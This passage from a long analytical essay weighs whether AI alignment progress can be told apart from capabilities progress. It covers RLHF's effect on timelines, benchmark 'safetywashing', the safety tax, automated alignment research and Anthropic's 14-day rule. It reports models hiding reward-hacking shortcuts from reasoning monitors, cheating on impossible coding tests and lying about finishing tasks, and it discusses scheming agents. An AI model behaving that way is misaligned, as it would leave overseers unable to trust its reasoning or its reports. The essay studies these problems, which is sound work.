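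They then estimated how much sooner the extra money would bring AGI. Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race between Google and Microsoft. If half of this effect is due to RLHF, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF sped up AGI by four to eight weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped it up by a few days.

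How much these numbers matter depends on when AGI arrives, though they look small compared with the two years lost in Soares's example. If slow alignment research needs 25 years and AGI is equally likely at any time between 10 and 60 years from now, losing eight weeks lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.3 percentage points. If all the likely dates fall within a single decade around the finishing date, the same loss lowers the chance by about 1.5 points. A safety benefit of similar size would offset either reduction.

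Both men were guessing a few months after the launch, before most of the investment boom. The boom makes the higher estimate more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because better models, coding tools and competition between companies also drew in money. No one can test how much investment a slightly worse chatbot would have attracted in 2023. Christiano's general argument was that safety researchers are a small share of the field, so they should account for a small share of its progress. That is a sensible starting point for an ordinary paper, but it is much less useful for judging a method chosen because it ended up in the most successful AI product of its time. Habryka made a similar point about ChatGPT itself.

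The evidence on whether RLHF sped up research is the thinnest. Christiano said that RLHF did not seem to increase the kinds of capability most relevant to danger, except indirectly by making AI more useful, and InstructGPT's test scores are consistent with this. But to apply RLHF to language models, the OpenAI team had to build a lot of software for training them by reinforcement learning, and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. The general recipe has also proved useful for capabilities. In mathematics, for example, DeepSeek used a proof verifier as the reward model. However, reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, so someone would probably have tried it on language models for mathematics or code even without RLHF. Nobody has estimated how much later that would have happened.

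### What safety gained

RLHF had some immediate benefits for safety. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. Ouyang and colleagues had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and they wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they obeyed harmful requests. They expected that the same method could teach models to refuse, and companies later used it that way.

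Christiano cared more about the research that RLHF would make possible. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements, so they saw no reason to study what might go wrong with it. Once the method worked, researchers could study models that learned to mislead or overpower their overseers, instead of arguing about whether such models would exist. The method's success also showed that some earlier alignment work was unnecessary, because that work assumed AI would need far more human feedback than people could provide.

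One objection is that RLHF hides problems, since it trains models to produce answers that look good even if they are bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without it, or use a weak overseer and check the results with a stronger one. He also doubted that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, since they could have covered up the same faults with cruder methods. This is plausible, and it fits Microsoft's decision to release the Bing chatbot with obvious faults.

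Ngo says that most of the ambitious work RLHF was supposed to lead to never happened, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither got far. Ngo understates the progress, since the AI critics that caught errors in ChatGPT's training data are roughly what Christiano's team had hoped to build towards.

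Sam Marks, replying to *What just happened?*, objects that Ngo assumes the safety benefits were close to zero. Marks points out that current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. Like Nielsen, he expects progress on alignment to make AI easier to sell, though he thinks companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of that to luck. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how today's models would behave if developers had trained them by imitation alone, and companies have had little commercial reason to find out.

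## Whether progress on the two can be measured separately

The argument over RLHF would be easier to settle if people could measure separately how much a piece of work improves alignment and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who ask authors to report both, warned that safety scores can rise simply because a model has become more capable. In 2024 both joined a larger team that checked the field's best-known safety benchmarks and concluded that around half were closely tied to capabilities.

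### One score for capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, started from the results of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that all 12 had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models. A model's capabilities score is

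*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounts for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among the base models. A capabilities bar is therefore a fair summary of what these tests cover.

The team ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and the team called any correlation below 0.4 low. The table gives some results for chat models.

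| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| TAP | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −0.428 |
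| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

A developer can raise the first four scores by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property, as it does with calibration. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds to the calibration error a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. That term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated. Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation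 of 0.955 with the Brier score and 0.201 with calibration error alone.

The correlations at the two ends of the table need careful interpretation. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and inverts the score, so a strong negative correlation was almost guaranteed. QuALITY is a set of questions that researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight. Its correlation shows that more capable models answer the questions better, as expected. It doesn't show whether helping a weak judge catch a strong model's errors improves safety, because that experiment compares the same judge with and without help. Ren and colleagues reply that norms such as holding the model constant are weak, and that researchers tend to drop them once a benchmark becomes popular.

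### Checking for a remainder

The invented models below show how a safety score can rise only because capabilities did.

| Model | Capabilities | Safety score | Safety score expected from capabilities | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D, a larger version of C | 90 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| E, which is C after new safety training | 58 | 61 | 49 | +12 |

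Models A to D all fit the rule that the safety score is 20 plus half the capabilities score. D's developer could truthfully announce the highest safety score so far, but 65 is the score the rule gives for a model that capable. E has a lower safety score than D, but it is the only model whose safety has improved by more than its capabilities explain. The new training also lowered E's capabilities score by two points.

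Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check using ranks. They predicted each model's rank on two safety tests from its rank on MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, and then compared the prediction errors on the two safety tests. For two tests of willingness to help with harmful requests, the errors had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, so something other than knowledge was making some models more willing than others on both tests.

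Much of the difference in safety scores seems to depend on who made the model. After adjustment for models' knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how often models avoided blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards). This is the best evidence so far that safety scores measure something besides capability. But because it comes from comparing finished products, it can't show which of a developer's choices made the difference.

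A remainder also depends on what the capabilities score leaves out. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, so those skills would show up in the remainder as if they were safety. The adjustment can also remove too much. If the companies with the most capable models also work hardest on safety, subtracting whatever correlates with capability removes some of the effect of their safety work too.

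### Honesty and agents

The 2024 results mostly concern models that are now well out of date. Later studies support one pattern in them: scores on tests of what a model knows rise with capabilities, but scores on tests of what it does under pressure often don't. Ren and colleagues noticed this difference between ETHICS and the sycophancy test but warned against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark.

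MASK, the honesty test from the Llama experiment, is designed to separate the two. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that testers first find out what answer a model gives without pressure to lie, then apply that pressure and check whether the model contradicts itself. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore still be honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a correlation of −0.599 between compute and honesty. None of the leading models it shows was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. One possible reason for the decline in honesty is that larger models are better at playing whatever part the prompt gives them. If so, their lower scores partly reflect greater capability.

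Results for AI agents are less stable. Wang and colleagues found that knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The −0.44 came from 21 models and shrank to −0.16 when the team added newer ones, for a total of 40, which makes it a weaker warning about capable models than it first appeared. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared as models were added, with the correlation going from −0.64 for seven models to 0.02 for 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 models would have produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

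They also looked for a single safety score, like the one that works for capabilities, but didn't find one. The median correlation between the safety benchmarks was only 0.22. Eighteen models are too few to rule out such a score, but so far the evidence fits the complaint that alignment has no single scale.

Some of the tests have simpler faults. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, but the main score gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can earn points because it lacks the ability to complete the task.

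The scoring method can change a benchmark's result even when the model's answers stay the same. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored answers to the harmful requests in five benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on each set of prompts. On one set, 97 per cent of answers counted as unsafe under the benchmark's own method and about 12 per cent under another's. Across 13 open models, changing the scoring method typically moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under most methods, but a model adapted for finance moved by nine places out of 13.

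### What a correlation leaves open

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities doesn't show that the same work improved both. Rich companies can afford more computing power and larger safety teams, so their models might do well on both for separate reasons. This explanation is less convincing for base models, which haven't had the extra training that makes a chat model behave well. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.697 with capabilities, so scale itself probably helps with that test.

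A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. Wrong medical advice harms people even if the next model will give less of it. The correlation is a reason to expect improvement without special effort, and Ren and colleagues sensibly suggest that safety researchers work on problems that larger models won't fix. A low correlation proves even less, since a benchmark with random scores would have one. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is little indication of a benchmark's quality.

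Their broadest conclusion, that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research, goes further than their evidence, which shows only that existing benchmarks labelled "alignment" mostly track capabilities. A theorist worried about systems far more capable than people could accept all the study's results and reply that none of these benchmarks tests for that danger. The team itself says that if such dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

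The pattern may also not hold for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Two models that differ only in this respect would usually get the same score. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the model would have to behave the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

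### What safety training costs

Researchers can learn more about causes by testing a model before and after changing it. They use this design to measure the "safety tax" or "alignment tax", the performance a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero, so this measure does not record gains.

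*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says the tax "inevitably" follows from safety training. It summarises work by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also summarises work by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model separately on two sets of safety examples and found that the safer of the two resulting models had lost more ability.

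Later experiments suggest that much of the loss comes from how the training is done. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of training a reasoning model to refuse harmful questions. Ordinary training adjusts every parameter, while LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The researchers trained the model on harmful questions paired with refusals, then tested it on further harmful questions and on mathematics, science and coding. They report that LoRA avoids the loss.

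*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead rewrites two sets of safety examples to resemble the output of the model being trained. Developers usually get such examples from people or another model, so the reasoning in them differs from what the model itself would write. After training on the rewritten examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher with one set and 21.2 per cent higher with the other than after ordinary training on the unmodified examples, and safety held up. The further the examples were from the model's usual output, the more ability it lost.

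These gains are measured against a model that plain safety training had already damaged. They show that much of the damage was avoidable, but not whether safety training can make a model reason better than it did originally. InstructGPT improved in a different way, since raters preferred it despite its lower scores on some tests. Whether alignment training makes a model worse therefore depends partly on whether people judge it by test results or by usefulness.

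Improving a model's capabilities can also make it less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models and eight commercial ones, warns that later training, including training a model to imitate another, may systematically weaken the model's safety. The study also credits built-in reasoning for the results of the three safest models it tested, but two of them, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, come from OpenAI, so something else in OpenAI's training may explain their results. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had on average 11.5 per cent more calibration error than base models.

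Most of this work measures safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model could get a perfect safety score while also refusing many harmless requests, and math tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The experiments are good evidence that developers can teach a model to refuse without much loss of reasoning ability, but weak evidence about whether the same is true of teaching it to be honest under pressure or safe when it isn't being monitored.

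### Training that hid the problem

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which the obvious measure of alignment improved while the behaviour got worse. Models in training sometimes earn a reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can often catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Google analysed a training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on that reasoning.

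Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large gain in alignment.

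Even these two numbers can mislead when combined, because the 61 per cent fall is in a count of words, not of shortcuts. Google also looked at the solutions themselves and found that features associated with shortcuts had become 26 per cent more common. Suppose those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, and that the model took 100 at the start and mentioned about 89 of them. The total then rose to 126, and since the model mentioned only 63.6 per cent of these, the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Treating the 61 per cent as a fall in mentioned shortcuts would instead give a total of about 54, which would wrongly suggest that the model cheated only about half as often as before.

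A comparison run suggests that the change happened because training acted on the reasoning. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The run in which training acted on the reasoning was small and wasn't part of any production model, so its results aren't evidence of how often Gemini 4 Argon cheats.

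### What a separate measure would need

The Google case was informative because the company could compare similar runs with and without training pressure on the reasoning, and had evidence from the solutions as well as from what the model wrote. Anyone claiming that a method improves alignment separately from capabilities needs both a comparison like this and evidence beyond what the model writes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general, formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. If researchers could trace a rise in honesty to one part of a model's training, they would no longer have to infer the cause from dozens of models built by different companies.

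A model also shouldn't be able to pass the safety test by failing at the task or giving the same answer every time, and the result should hold under a different scoring method. The capability tests should cover the abilities that would make a system dangerous, including planning and tool use. With all this in place, a team could compare two methods by how much each improved honesty under pressure and how much it reduced performance in mathematics. Combining many such results into one alignment score would still require weights, and people who disagree about where the danger comes from would choose different ones.

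Those weights would have to reflect how often each failure happens and how bad it is, and present benchmarks offer little help with either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. They found that 79 per cent rely mainly or only on pass rates, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content, which doesn't look like an enormous difference. But the second kind is more than 100 times as common, so by their formula the model would give a harmful answer about self-harm once in 90,000 queries and one involving sexual content once in 110. (Their own table has a lower figure for the second, which doesn't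 match the formula.)

This works for harms that are already known, and Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for those. Cheng gives an example of what such tests can miss. Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as a record, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for that ability didn't exist yet. There are no recorded cases of an AI system attempting to take power, so the rate of such attempts can't be estimated from past cases.

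## AI that does research, and company rules that rely on the division

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, including research on alignment. A system that can design and run experiments could help make the next model safer or more powerful. Some researchers hope automated research will help alignment catch up with capabilities, while others expect it to help capabilities more. Anthropic has adopted a rule that lets its newest models do alignment research immediately but delays their use for capabilities research, so its staff have to tell the two apart.

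### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three kinds of figures to help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. They cover how much AI research and development AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

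According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. On that scale, AI leads a task if, roughly, it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

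Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated the tasks were. The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

Staff surveys have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that relied partly on a staff survey about using the company's model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as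 fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The 26 per cent is a single figure for AI research and development, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads a larger share of the safety work or of the capabilities work. If safety were a fifth of the work measured, the figure would be 26 per cent whether Claude led none of the safety work and 32.5 per cent of the rest, or all of the safety work and 7.5 per cent of the rest.

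Anthropic does distinguish safety research when it reports how it uses computing power. But according to IT之家, the company warns that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so safety's share of computing doesn't measure the total effort spent on it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other figures, such as how researchers divide their time, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Separate capabilities and safety figures for the work that Claude leads would be a good start, though somebody would have to decide which tasks belong in each.

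### The case for automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's main fear in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is that AI will massively speed up capabilities research while safety still depends on a small number of people working at human speed. Those people will run out of time unless the remaining safety work is small or developers hold back a great deal.

In the earlier invented example, alignment finishes after six years and capabilities after four, so alignment is two years late. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, capabilities finishes after two years and alignment is four years late. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment is only one year late, but dangerous AI still arrives two years sooner than it would have without automation.

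Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could align a superintelligence unaided could therefore also build an alignment MVP, which could then help them finish much faster. It might also help people align a superintelligence even if they could never do so unaided.

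Developers can train and improve an AI that does research much more easily if they can tell its good work from its bad work. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By one clear measurement | Reducing how often a model cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | By experiments, and by predictions that more experiments can test | Comparing methods of scalable oversight |
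| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether all the evidence shows that a system is safe |

Capabilities research benefits from many clear measurements, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Carlsmith points out that it also involves choosing and interpreting experiments, as alignment research does. He is fairly optimistic about automating both, because people have a good record of judging work in sciences such as physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, where even experts disagree for a long time.

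Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first. Large numbers of AI systems could then test ways of overseeing AI and look for hidden motives inside models, which would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he still thinks developers need to restrain capabilities, because the effort could fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few training examples or too little time, money and computing power.

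The numbers in the first row of the table can be misleading. Google's training run showed that a model can mention shortcuts less often while hiding more of them. An AI that does research and is rewarded for lowering such a number could produce that result much faster than a person would.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI tries to sabotage it. The team, which includes Geoffrey Irving, works at the UK's AI Security Institute. They imagine a series of AI agents, each helping people estimate the probability that the next one is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, people put the next agent to work.

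That estimate depends on judgements that nobody can check directly. Researchers can't give a dangerous AI a real chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer from those results about the system they care about. In capabilities research, by contrast, people can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again.

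Combining the evidence is another problem, because the conclusion could be badly wrong even if each paper is sound by itself. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent is scheming, and then get ten reassuring results, each twice as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the results are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they might deserve no more weight than one, which would leave the chance at about 33 per cent.

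People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. If developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. And reviewers may have to hurry if AI produces far more research than they can read.

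Some warning signs are already visible. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. These cases are evidence that AI does bad work under pressure, but because researchers caught them, they aren't evidence that reviewers will miss it.

Scientists usually find their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not find their mistakes in time, because people could deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices that the safety assessment was wrong.

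One response is to train AI on similar tasks whose results people can check, and hope that it does equally well on the tasks they can't, though nobody can directly confirm that it does. Another is to use scalable oversight to break a hard question into easier ones, but some of these will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods don't handle related pieces of evidence well.

Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely such a failure is, or show that AI already makes more undetected mistakes than people do. Their argument is strongest against letting AI decide whether the next system is safe, and much weaker against having AI run thousands of experiments that people then interpret. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, but expects people to be able to do more of that work themselves.

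### Whether both kinds of research need the same skills

In *What just happened?*, Ngo instead objects that training a model to do alignment research is "obviously extremely similar" to training it for capabilities work. He expects this work to speed up AI self-improvement much more than its advocates expect. If people had been automating alignment research a few years ago, he says, they might easily have invented reasoning models, especially if they had been trying to improve conceptual reasoning.

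Companies invented those models anyway, so the example shows only that such work could have brought them sooner. But experimental research is clearly similar in alignment and capabilities, since both require researchers to write code, design experiments, find mistakes and interpret results. A model made better at these tasks to help with alignment research will also be more useful to the team building its successor.

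The main uncertainty is whether capabilities and alignment research differ in the skills they need or in how easily people can check the results. If they differ in neither, training an AI for one also trains it for the other, and which field benefits more depends on the work people give it. If only the checking differs, automation will probably help capabilities more, because developers can train on clearer feedback and correct mistakes sooner. Automation would help alignment in particular if alignment needed a skill of its own that developers could train.

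Conceptual reasoning is the best candidate for such a skill, as Claude's blunders in decision theory suggested. But developers have no reliable way to score it, and companies badly want one for other purposes. Carlsmith accepts this and finds it reassuring, since companies will pay to solve the problem. Ngo thinks better oversight could produce good training data for current models, and so remove the next big obstacle to capabilities, without being reliable enough to oversee much more capable models.

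Ngo is probably right that people can't do much to make a model better at experimental alignment research without also making it better at capabilities research. This is a good reason to be wary of training models specifically for alignment research, but only a weak reason to avoid using models that already exist. Companies will train models to write code and run experiments whatever alignment researchers do. Once such a model exists, using it for alignment research adds little to its abilities, though some of the results may still help capabilities.

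### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's new rule restricts how people use a model without changing its abilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies need to slow down. He proposes a law that would, among other things, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models.

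Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal, which describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are everyday jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks this may be possible soon and that no company should do it. To draw a line in between, he suggests that for the first 60 to 90 days, nobody should be allowed to use a significantly more capable frontier model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". A government agency could extend this period.

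Anthropic is trying a shorter version voluntarily. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes a 14-day wait after the company trains each new frontier model, during which staff can't use the model for research aimed at making future generations more capable. They can use it for work specifically on safety and alignment if the company considers the model safe for internal use.

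As reported, the voluntary rule depends on the research's purpose, whereas the legal proposal's wording is closer to a test of its effects, so the two would treat some projects differently. Suppose a team uses the new model to build a better checker for written proofs, for the safety purpose of catching dishonest answers. The checker could also help train a more capable model, as one did at DeepSeek, so a rule based on effects might not allow the project at once, though a rule based on purpose probably would.

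Even when everybody agrees that a project is alignment research, the rule may not keep its results out of capabilities research. If the team finishes the checker on the tenth day, capabilities researchers could start using it right away with an older model. The rule only delays the help they get from the newest model, so they can also keep using older models for their own research throughout the 14 days.

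The rule is voluntary, so Anthropic applies it to its own work and no regulator enforces it. But Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors, so they can verify its safety practices. They could check doubtful cases if they could see which projects had used the new model, when, and what for.

### What critics say about the wait

The most obvious complaint is that 14 days is too short. The Straits Times notes that this is well below the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to commercial pressure. Amodei says the period may grow, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one.

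If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 per cent of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up half to three-quarters. The longer wait would give alignment researchers a real head start with each model, as long as the company provided enough people and computing power to use the extra time. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, safety, monitoring and related work, which should help.

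Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He gives the project's estimates of how much each wait would delay two milestones.

| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

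These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They assume that developers keep observing the wait as AI progress accelerates, and the estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

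Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and likes the idea of practising with it. But he thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. If that limit covered safety research too, nobody would have to decide which projects counted as safety and which as capabilities. It would also probably slow capabilities research more than safety research, which usually uses less computing power.

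Others doubt the company's motives. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether this was "safety-washing", since the company might have been about to spend that time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a deception. The same doubt applies to the 14 days, since a company might spend two weeks testing a new model before using it widely anyway. Outsiders can't tell how much the rule changes unless they know what the company did before.

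Amodei hopes that good practices at Anthropic will spread to other companies, partly because job candidates will ask for them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but thinks that Anthropic's standards are "still woefully inadequate" and that the company also encourages others to race by racing ahead itself. If other companies copied the 14-day wait, each could define capabilities research differently, and the one with the narrowest definition would lose the least time.

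### Rules that work without a sharp line

Many rules work even though the things they separate differ only by degree. Some use a number as a stand-in for the property that matters. Most countries, for example, set a legal alcohol limit for drivers, although nobody suddenly becomes dangerous on reaching it. Anthropic has suggested using numerical thresholds in a similar way to decide which AI companies a law should cover. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations could include smaller developers. But Radar Digital reports that, to be covered, a company would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

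Numbers work well for deciding who has to wait and for how long, but they help less in deciding whether a project is capabilities research, because there is no agreed way to measure that. Other fields handle similar cases by deciding in advance which rules apply to mixed activities. Doctors, for example, sometimes treat patients and test the treatment at the same time. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement behind American rules on medical experiments, advises that an activity that includes any research should go through ethical review. A committee does the review, so the decision isn't left to the doctor who wants to run the study.

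An accounting rule is even closer to Anthropic's problem. Under international standards, a company can count some of its development spending as an asset, which makes its profits look better, but it can't do this with research spending. If it can't tell the two apart within a project, it has to treat all of the spending as research. The company therefore gains nothing by keeping the distinction vague.

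Anthropic could do the same by making every mixed project wait. It could let the new model look for security holes or test itself for deception straight away, but make the team with the proof checker wait until day 15. Some useful safety work would start two weeks late, but that delay seems minor compared with the benefit of a rule that outsiders could check. The embedded evaluators could decide the remaining cases, since they don't gain from an early start.

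The problems grow with the length of the wait. At 90 days, a strict rule could hold up a lot of work on scalable oversight, and researchers would have good reason to ask for exceptions. Companies would also gain much more by labeling their capabilities research as alignment. A rough definition of alignment research is probably good enough for a 14-day wait, but a long pause that exempted such research would need either a much better definition or officials whom both companies and their critics trusted to decide what qualifies.
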